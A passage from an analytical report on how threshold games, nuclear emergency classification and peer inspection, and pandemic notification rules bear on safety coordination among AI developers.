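The players in these games knew how likely each possible threshold was. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty was especially damaging when players did not know these probabilities. It helped to have early signs that others would contribute and share the burden fairly. Still, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

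### Reviewing pledges and sharing a commitment

One possible remedy for empty pledges is to let the parties review them, as the Paris Agreement does. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Groups with a review process set higher targets and their players pledged more, but average contributions hardly changed.

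Changing what parties negotiate over seems more promising. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had players negotiate one of three things: individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement; a common package with different terms for each party, as in the Kyoto Protocol; or a single commitment that applied equally to all, such as a minimum carbon price. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation.

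The chip game helps explain why. A player who buys an additional expensive chip alone spends €1 and gets back €0.20. If she can instead raise a level that binds everyone, all ten players buy an additional chip, and she spends €1 and gets back €2. She no longer has a reason to argue for a low level, although she might still cheat if nobody enforced it.

AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to the Paris approach, because each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The experiment's results support negotiating one test and one minimum safeguard for all companies. However, a uniform carbon price has a simple unit that every country can understand, and AI safety has no such unit yet.

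### Experiments on technology races

None of these games offers a prize for getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added one. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played online, in pairs, as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, a company chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with an expected length of nine. The company ahead at the end won £2, or the two companies shared the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings from the race. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

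Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both higher risk levels. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two companies that always chose safe development could expect to earn about £1.18 each over nine rounds, compared with about £0.14 each if both always chose unsafe development. But a company that chose unsafe development in one round, against a rival that was always safe, would win the race and could expect to earn about £1.99.

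The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the analysis planned in advance, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both companies had just chosen safe development, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the main analysis.

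The players could not make promises, and a setback harmed only the company that suffered it. The experiment suggests that unsafe behaviour can spread from one rival to another, but it did not test whether a commitment would stop the spread. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns next.

Other researchers have replaced the people with language models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts them in a six-player version of Milinski's game, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts two to five of them in an AI race game. In the race, some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of play and calculating expected payoffs. Changing how the models had to express their answers could also change their later choices. So their behaviour is a poor guide to what people or companies would do.

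### From students to AI developers

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew one another only by letters of the alphabet and played for money only once. AI developers might be more trustworthy because they know who has broken a promise and will deal with one another for years, or less trustworthy because they have far more at stake. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

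The experiments' fixed rules also leave out uncertainties that AI developers face. Every student knew the price of a chip and the range of possible losses, and a computer recorded every purchase accurately. Developers have to guess how much they will lose by holding back, and they cannot see everything their rivals are doing. They also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's different treatment of cyber capability showed. Their uncertainty is closer to that of players who don't even know the odds.

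Mengesha cites the 2012 experiment as a warning for AI, but he overstates its result. Cooperation collapsed only when the location of the threshold was uncertain, but he writes that uncertainty about its consequences has the same effect. He also blames the collapse on doubts about what others will do. Such doubts may have contributed, but they are not needed to explain it. With a threshold between 100 and 200, a player certain that the other nine would buy 20 chips each would still be €8 better off, on average, buying only the ten cheap ones.

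The students could see everyone's pledges, much as companies could see one another's plans in Mengesha's proposed registry, but cooperation still collapsed. This weakens the case for relying on transparency alone. A registry should help most when developers already agree on where the danger begins.

Where they don't agree, they could choose a line themselves, such as a score in a specified test above which each company must stop. A company that carried on would pay a forfeit larger than its gain from doing so. The line might be in the wrong place, but everyone would know where it was. For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend enforcement through measures such as trade restrictions, because fear of an uncertain threshold is too weak a deterrent.

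Fear could be enough if the loss were much larger. By the formula for the chip game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would give each player a reason to do her full share as long as the others did theirs, even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. A developer convinced that a disaster would destroy the company or kill its leaders might hold back despite great uncertainty about where the danger lies. But the calculation includes only the developer's own expected loss, which may be far smaller than the loss to everyone else.

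## Case history: nuclear safety

The US nuclear industry began setting its own danger thresholds after an accident showed that it lacked them. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water, and part of its core melted. The operators did not declare an emergency until almost 7 a.m. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children living nearby to leave, and more than 100,000 people left.

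In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, began to reconsider emergency planning. Its 1980 rule made a plant's licence depend partly on whether the surrounding state and local governments had workable emergency plans. Companies therefore had a reason to pay for preparations that mostly protect other people. But the rule also gave local governments considerable power over licensing. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, partly because the county refused to take part in evacuation planning.

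### From an instrument reading to an emergency class

US plants sort emergencies into four classes. The trigger for each is an emergency action level, a threshold operators can observe, such as a pressure reading or a power failure of a stated length. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, set out model thresholds in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), and the NRC endorsed them in *Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-01, Revision 6* (2013). Each plant adapts them to its own equipment.

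Many of the thresholds concern three barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system that encloses the reactor's water, and the containment building. Others concern the radiation dose that people at the edge of the site might receive, as a share of the dose at which federal guides advise protecting the public. The table gives some of the main thresholds in the 2012 edition, which the industry has since revised, and the responses that the NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes.

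| Class | Barriers | Possible dose, as a share of the guide level | Electrical power | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | No loss necessary | No release needing action off site | No off-site supply for 15 minutes | Plant staff get ready |
| Alert | Cladding or cooling system lost or threatened | Over 1% | Only one source left for 15 minutes | Emergency staff stand by and authorities receive plant data |
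| Site area emergency | Any two lost or threatened | Over 10% | No mains-type (AC) power for 15 minutes | Response centres open and evacuation staff go to their posts |
| General emergency | Two lost, third lost or threatened | Over 100% | No AC power for a prolonged period | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

A plant enters a class when it meets any one of that class's thresholds. If it meets thresholds for several classes, the highest class applies, but two alerts do not add up to a site area emergency. Loss of power moves a plant into higher classes early because a long blackout stops the cooling pumps, and analyses of many reactors found that such blackouts are a leading contributor to the risk of core damage.

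The scheme leaves some room for judgement. A director who expects the plant to cross a threshold soon should declare the emergency at once, and may also declare one for conditions that no threshold covers. Operators must check that a reading is genuine, and the fifteen-minute delays screen out momentary faults. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns against overestimating danger as well as underestimating it, since an evacuation can injure people.

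### Minutes allowed

Operators have fifteen minutes to declare an emergency once they have indications that the plant has exceeded an action level. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50* states that this is not a grace period for repairing the fault to avoid a declaration. Without that rule, an operator who hoped to fix the problem would always have a reason to wait, which is the kind of loophole Schelling warned about.

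The plant then has fifteen minutes to notify state and local authorities and, according to NRC guidance, an hour from the declaration to notify the NRC. Suppose a plant loses all AC power at 2.00 a.m. The operators assess the situation while they wait to see whether power returns, so they should be ready to declare a site area emergency at 2.15. The plant must notify the state by 2.30 and the NRC by 3.15. If officials decide that the public must act urgently, sirens and broadcasts should reach nearly everyone within about ten miles in roughly another fifteen minutes.

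Local authorities know in advance what each declaration means. The company must agree on the initial action levels with them, obtain the NRC's approval, and review the levels with them every year. Emergency plans are public and name the officials who can order an evacuation. In Mengesha's terms, plant operators share much of their decision logic as well as their triggers.

Common definitions still matter at the bottom of the emergency scale. In a review of emergencies declared in 2020, the NRC counted seven unusual events, the lowest class, at power reactors. Two occurred at sites that had not adopted the 2012 version of the scheme, and probably neither would have counted as an emergency under it. There is almost no experience at the top of the scale. No US power plant has declared a general emergency, the highest class, since Three Mile Island. The Vogtle plant in Georgia declared a site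 area emergency, one class lower, in March 1990, during a 36-minute blackout after a truck hit equipment in its electrical yard and a backup generator failed.

### Telling other countries

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials traced the radioactive material to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening in a short television announcement.

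Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a country must report an accident that has released or may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. It must give the accident's time, place and nature to the agency and to the affected states, directly or through the agency.

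The convention's duty to notify is much looser than the American one. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in minutes and no fine for failing to report. The country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. French analysts traced it to a region between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to threaten health, so whoever released it could argue that the convention did not apply.

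This episode and Chernobyl suggest that detection does more than the convention to expose a government that wants to hide an accident. The convention mainly helps governments that are willing to report, by specifying whom they must notify and what they must tell them. This is still useful because a government that trusts others to report has less need to investigate every odd reading as a possible disaster.

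A companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance, covers emergency help. Countries tell the agency which experts and equipment they could lend, and a country facing an emergency can request them. No country has to send help, and the country that requests it normally remains in charge on its own territory.

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to give the public a common measure of an event's severity. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, with each step representing a roughly tenfold increase. Three Mile Island rates 5 and Chernobyl 7. Mengesha treats the scale as a tool for use in a crisis, but its designers intended it for communication, not for deciding on emergency measures. The country concerned assigns the rating, often before it knows how much radioactive material has escaped. Japan first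 rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7 only after a month, so an evacuation that depended on the final rating would have come far too late.

### Inspection by competitors

In December 1979 US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A presidential commission on Three Mile Island had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities, typically for about two weeks every two years, and gives each plant a grade. The reports stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold its copies from a consumer group because the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

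The most important audience for a plant's ranking is other chief executives. They see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session at an annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive who might not be bothered by a fine can find it harder to face colleagues who know that his plant ranked last.

INPO also has some material power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in INPO's first fifteen years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had resolved safety problems. The industry's mutual insurer considers a plant's INPO grade when setting premiums. Its members own it jointly, so a badly run plant threatens the other members' money as well as their reputation.

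*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the best-known account of why companies accepted this. The title refers to their belief that another accident anywhere could turn the public and politicians against every plant in the country. Each company stood to lose enough from another's accident to make policing the others worthwhile. It also helped that most utilities then held regional monopolies. Unlike AI developers, they did not compete for customers, so they gave up little by sharing what they knew about pumps and training.

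Confidentiality makes engineers more likely to admit a fault, because the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether an inspection was demanding or whether a company ignored a warning. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. Peer pressure changed the leadership only after this order had stopped the plant from earning money, when INPO sent the owner's board a scathing report and the company's two most senior executives left.

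After Chernobyl, operators extended the idea to other countries by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members include nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor. Like INPO, WANO uses visiting experts and confidential reports, but it covers countries with very different regulators. For two decades, it also reviewed members less often than INPO did and gave them more freedom to decline reviews.

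### Paying for another company's accident

American law gives reactor owners a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended in 1975, each plant must carry liability insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all reactor owners share the excess. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to roughly $15 billion.

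Suppose an accident causes $8 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays $500 million, which leaves $7.5 billion to be split among the 95 reactors, or about $79 million each. A company with ten reactors elsewhere pays about $790 million for another company's mistake, so it has good reason to want INPO to be strict.

The effect on the company that caused the accident is weaker. It loses its reactor, but for that reactor it pays the pool the same $79 million that other companies pay for each of theirs, about 1 per cent of the public's losses. The law also caps the industry's total liability, so any compensation beyond the pool depends on Congress. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy. Supporters answer that without it nobody would build reactors, and that victims can collect from a pool more reliably than from a bankrupt utility. The pool has never paid out. Claims and legal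 costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, which ordinary insurance covered.

Some researchers propose similar pools for AI developers. The nuclear pool works as a commitment because companies accept the debt as a condition of their licence, before anyone knows whose plant will fail.

### Why American plants improved

According to INPO's figures, the typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and about one by the mid-1990s. These shutdowns are a useful measure because they usually follow a fault or mistake and are hard for plants to conceal.

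Rees, drawing on more than a hundred interviews, presents INPO as a powerful force behind the change. The interviews can show what managers believed and how the pressure reached them, but they cannot isolate INPO's effect. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group of similar plants outside it.

Federal regulation of nuclear power also changed a great deal in the same years. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* emphasises stringent inspection rules and new training standards for operators. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* likewise credits regulation and enforcement, and traces the safety culture back to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. Some evidence suggests that outside inspectors find problems that insiders miss. A late-1990s study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy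 group, found that plant workers and NRC inspectors had each identified problems at the plants it monitored, while the companies' internal auditors had identified none. However, these auditors worked for the plants they examined, unlike INPO's visiting teams.

Other critics complained that the regulator was too weak to deserve much credit. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If he was right, industry efforts probably explain more of the improvement in the 1980s. But the NRC could still close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom.

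Engineers also learned from experience. They replaced unreliable parts and trained operators on better simulators. INPO collected and circulated fault reports, so some of this learning may be due to INPO, although plants would have learned something without it.

Researchers have firmer evidence about market incentives, because these changed at some plants but not others. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that earned money only when they had electricity to sell. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associated deregulation and consolidation with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors were out of service less often and for less time. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared safety records before and after the sales with those of plants that were not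 sold. Safety did not deteriorate at the sold plants, and it improved on some measures.

These sales came too late to explain most of the fall in shutdowns, but they show that profit can favour safety when the faults that endanger the public also interrupt production. A company that sells power by the hour wants reliable pumps. It has much less reason to build a seawall against a wave that may not come for a thousand years, because the wall costs money now and adds nothing to output. Shutdown rates are therefore a poor measure of how well an industry has prepared for rare disasters.

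The evidence does not allow anyone to divide the credit precisely. William Reilly, co-chair of the national commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, considered INPO as a model for a similar body for drilling companies. He regarded INPO as a great success that complemented government regulation but could not replace it. He wanted the drilling body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

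### Fukushima

Japan had peer reviews, emergency laws and a regulator when an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid on 11 March 2011. A tsunami then flooded the emergency power supplies, and three reactor cores melted.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant's defences could withstand a wave of about six metres. In 2008, engineers at its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a wave of more than fifteen metres was possible. The company asked for further study and had not built new defences when the tsunami struck in 2011. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that regulators had excused plants from preparing for a long blackout and had asked the power companies to help write the justification.

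The emergency procedures failed too, although the first trigger worked. TEPCO reported at 4.45 p.m. that the plant had reached the legal threshold for a nuclear emergency, but the prime minister did not declare one until 7.03 p.m. The government ordered people within three kilometres to leave at 9.23 p.m., and the inquiry found that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident by then. The law had provided for a permanent emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant, where officials and the company were to work together. The earthquake damaged the centre's power and communications, and it lacked filters to keep out radioactive particles, so the staff abandoned it after four days.

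Peer review did not correct the weak defences. Before 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how well staff operated a plant and largely did not examine its design or protection against natural hazards. Another Japanese company had built the Onagawa plant closer to the earthquake's centre but on higher ground, and it survived. TEPCO could have learned from Onagawa, but nobody could make it do so. WANO later extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design, and required one at least every four years.

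In Nilsen (2026), *Trump has undermined the agency*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane describes years of collusion and "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. The inquiry's findings support her account. When companies and inspectors both have a reason to avoid learning about an expensive danger, adding more of the same inspectors does not help.

### Shared equipment

US plants could also lose all power in a disaster larger than their designers had expected. In March 2012 the NRC ordered them to plan a three-stage response. Operators would first rely on installed equipment such as batteries, then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the plant, and finally bring in more equipment from elsewhere. A second order required gauges showing how much water covered the used fuel in storage pools, because uncertainty about those pools had distracted decision-makers during the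 Japanese accident.

For the third stage, the industry set up two national stores in 2014, near Memphis and Phoenix. Each holds five sets of heavy equipment, and the operators aim to deliver what a plant needs within 24 hours. Plants had to fit compatible connections so that a generator from either store would work at any plant. The stores are a national version of the shared pipe between Upton and Lowford, and the companies paid for them in advance.

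Sharing ten sets costs much less than buying one for each of more than fifty sites. Sharing works only if few plants need help at once and roads or aircraft are usable after a disaster. No real accident has tested either assumption. The regulator's backing made the arrangement more binding than voluntary mutual aid, since a company that failed to prepare risked its licence. In 2015 the NRC proposed turning the orders into a general rule, with training and exercises, and it adopted a rule in 2019.

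### Cutting inspections after success

In March 2026 the NRC voted to shrink its inspection programme. The vote and related changes will cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 50 per cent cut in security inspections. Before the vote, Nilsen reported a proposed 56 per cent cut in emergency preparedness inspections, the largest in any category she listed.

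The NRC argues that plants perform better than they did in 2000 and that many inspections find very little. There is some evidence for this. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. Even an NRC employee who worried about the cuts told Nilsen they were unlikely to lead to another major accident.

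But when inspectors find few problems, the inspections may be unnecessary, or companies may be behaving well because they expect them. Emergency preparedness is especially hard to judge, since a neglected plan causes no trouble until there is an emergency. The same employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. Macfarlane and other critics also worry about the agency's independence, because the White House can now review its safety rules.

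The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) allows staff to increase inspections again after "a significant decline in safety performance". It does not define such a decline, so the regulator's if-then commitment has a vague trigger. The NRC also plans a broad assessment by December 2028 and will then review its agreement with INPO. In the meantime, the industry's own inspectors may have to do more with less government support. Reilly doubted that an industry body could succeed under those conditions.

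The emergency rules may also change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal, published by early July, that would let every type of reactor use what the NRC calls performance-based emergency planning, with planning zones fitted to the design. A small reactor that could release little radiation may not need a ten-mile zone. But neighbouring plants could then have different emergency arrangements, which would make it harder for local officials to learn a common procedure.

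### Hotlines between nuclear powers

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to send, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, exchanging about twenty messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and had no other purpose. The link let him explain a sudden military movement before the Soviets had to guess at its purpose, though nobody can know what they would have concluded without the message.

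Nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle routine notices about missile launches, inspections and weapons. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. Daily traffic keeps the equipment working and the staff practised, which a hotline reserved for emergencies cannot do. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped most of these notices, but said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The channel stayed open after the suspension, but carried only the notices that both governments still chose to send.

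## Case history: pandemic preparedness

Governments need early warning of outbreaks even more than of reactor accidents, because infected travellers can cross a border before they feel ill. But when a government reports an outbreak, other countries may shut out its people and goods. Rules on outbreaks are therefore meant both to speed up warnings and to limit border closures.

The main rules are the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, two years after the respiratory disease SARS spread from China to more than two dozen countries. The old version covered only a few named diseases, so no state had to report a new disease.

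### From a hospital to an international emergency

A health ministry that learns of a worrying event must answer the four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations. CDC's *International Health Regulations* lists them as whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk for travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. Whatever the answers, it must also notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype.

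Suppose a ministry hears at 9 a.m. on Monday that six workers from one market have severe pneumonia and that nobody can identify the cause. It has 48 hours to assess the report. The illness is serious and unexpected, so two of the answers are yes, even though nobody knows yet whether it spreads between people. The ministry then has 24 hours to notify WHO, so WHO should know by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

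Neither clock starts until someone reports the cases to the ministry. A state that rarely looks for outbreaks, or whose doctors are afraid to report them, can therefore let an outbreak go unreported without missing a deadline.

WHO can partly get round this by using unofficial sources, such as news reports, other governments and ProMED, an online service where health workers share reports of outbreaks. It must then ask the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to reply with the information it has (slides from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, 2023). If the state turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO can tell other governments what it knows. Under the old text, WHO "may" do this when the risk is great enough. Amendments agreed in 2024 changed "may" to "should" (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024).

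WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that control measures are likely to fail or that other countries must act at once. The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO therefore does not create common knowledge by itself, contrary to Mengesha's suggestion, because WHO must still announce the information.

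The biggest announcement under the Regulations is a public health emergency of international concern. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after consulting the affected state and, normally, an emergency committee of outside experts. If the state still disagrees after 48 hours, the Director-General can go ahead once the committee has met. The declaration allows WHO to issue recommendations, which expire after three months unless it renews them. Although the Regulations set out in detail how an emergency is declared, they don't require governments to follow the recommendations.

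### Ebola in West Africa

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but the authorities did not declare an outbreak until March 2014, according to the broadcaster KSAT (2026). In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, after more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. By the end, more than 28,600 people had fallen ill and 11,325 had died.

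A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reported in 2015 that WHO had delayed the declaration without justification. It also found that WHO lacked the staff and the culture to run an emergency response. Internal emails published by the Associated Press showed officials worrying in June 2014 that a declaration might anger the affected countries, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca.

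The panel recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could warn the world without using its strongest measure. When there is only one level, every declaration is a major step, which gives officials a reason to wait for more evidence. American reactor operators, by contrast, have four classes of emergency and can declare the lower ones without alarming many people. But when states amended the Regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" and instead added a level above the existing one.

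### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals an urgent notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaked, and ProMED circulated the news that day. WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January and received confirmation on 3 January, about a day past the 24-hour deadline. Devex, citing a chronology by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reports that China took more than a week in all to confirm the cases. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

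WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and the Director-General waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. An independent panel led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later concluded that he could have done so at least a week earlier.

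The panel was more critical of how governments responded to the emergency declaration. Most waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. Many acted only after 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the Regulations. By then there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Declaring the emergency earlier might have saved a week, but most governments did not use the six weeks between the declaration and 11 March.

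A few governments had decided beforehand what to do. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to make tests, and approved the first one a week later. The experience of MERS may also have made South Koreans more willing to cooperate, so the new procedure may not fully explain the country's early success.

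The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, but states did not give WHO that power in 2024.

### Measuring the delays

Countries have become faster at finding outbreaks. Using WHO's outbreak reports, Chan and colleagues (2010) estimated that the median time from an outbreak's start to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2009, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, which examined 398 outbreaks over the same years, found that governments had become quicker to report publicly. The revised Regulations may have helped, but so did the internet, and SARS alarmed governments in the middle of the period.

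Outbreaks took longer to detect in poor and violent places. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* found a median delay of 29 days across the 16 outbreaks for which it had dates. These studies also leave out outbreaks that nobody detected.

Faster detection does not guarantee faster notification. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports that the median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4.

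In 2021 the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one more day, and complete a set of early response measures within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* tested the target on past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* later examined Cambodia, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* examined Thailand.

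| | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Cambodia, 2023–2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Thailand, 2024–2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

Thailand met each target at least 73 per cent of the time, but half its events missed at least one, and a delay at any step slows the whole response. These percentages cover only events with recorded dates, and only 58 per cent of events had enough dates to score all three steps. For respiratory infections, which include the most likely causes of a pandemic, Thailand met the notification target only 60 per cent of the time.

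The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 missed the first target by weeks. WHO said on 20 May that the epidemic had probably started two months earlier (Reuters, 2026). According to the health-policy site Think Global Health (2026), WHO first learned of a suspected outbreak on 5 May, and the outbreak was announced publicly on 15 May, after laboratory confirmation. By then there were 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when the West African outbreak became public. The tests most widely available in the country did not reliably detect this species of the virus, Bundibugyo, and samples had to be sent to the capital. Fighting in the region made both problems worse. Critics also blame cuts in American aid, which had paid for local health workers who watched for outbreaks.

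WHO's Director-General declared an emergency two days after the announcement. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said this was the first time anyone in his post had done so before convening the committee. In 2014 the same step had taken more than four months. Yet by 17 November WHO had recorded more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine, so a faster declaration might have achieved more against another virus. Still, the largest delay came before any of the Regulations' deadlines had begun to run, and only more testing could have shortened it, not a duty to report.

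### The price of an honest report

In 1994, India reported an outbreak of plague in Surat. Other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, and India lost well over a billion dollars in trade and tourism, although only a few dozen people died. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the same day, and the United States and much of Europe soon followed.

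Such reactions can give a government reason to hide an outbreak. Suppose it expects a report to cost it 100 in lost trade and bring help worth 20, for a net loss of 80. If it stays silent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and costs nothing. Otherwise the world finds out anyway, and the government loses 130, because the outbreak has grown and nobody trusts it. Its expected loss from silence is therefore 65, which is less than the 80 it would lose by reporting.

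Better outside detection would persuade the government to report, because silence costs more than reporting once the chance of discovery exceeds about 62 per cent. Gentler treatment of governments that report promptly would have the same effect. If their trade losses fell to 50, reporting would cost only 30. The same arithmetic applies whenever an organisation has to report on itself, including when AI developers face deadlines for reporting incidents, as they now do.

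Hospital directors and provincial officials make this calculation too, and they may fear dismissal more than the national government fears lost trade.

The Regulations are supposed to limit those restrictions. Under Article 43, a state may go beyond WHO's recommendations only if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect its people equally well. If its measures significantly disrupt travel or trade, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why. WHO can ask it to reconsider, but neither WHO nor the harmed country can impose a penalty.

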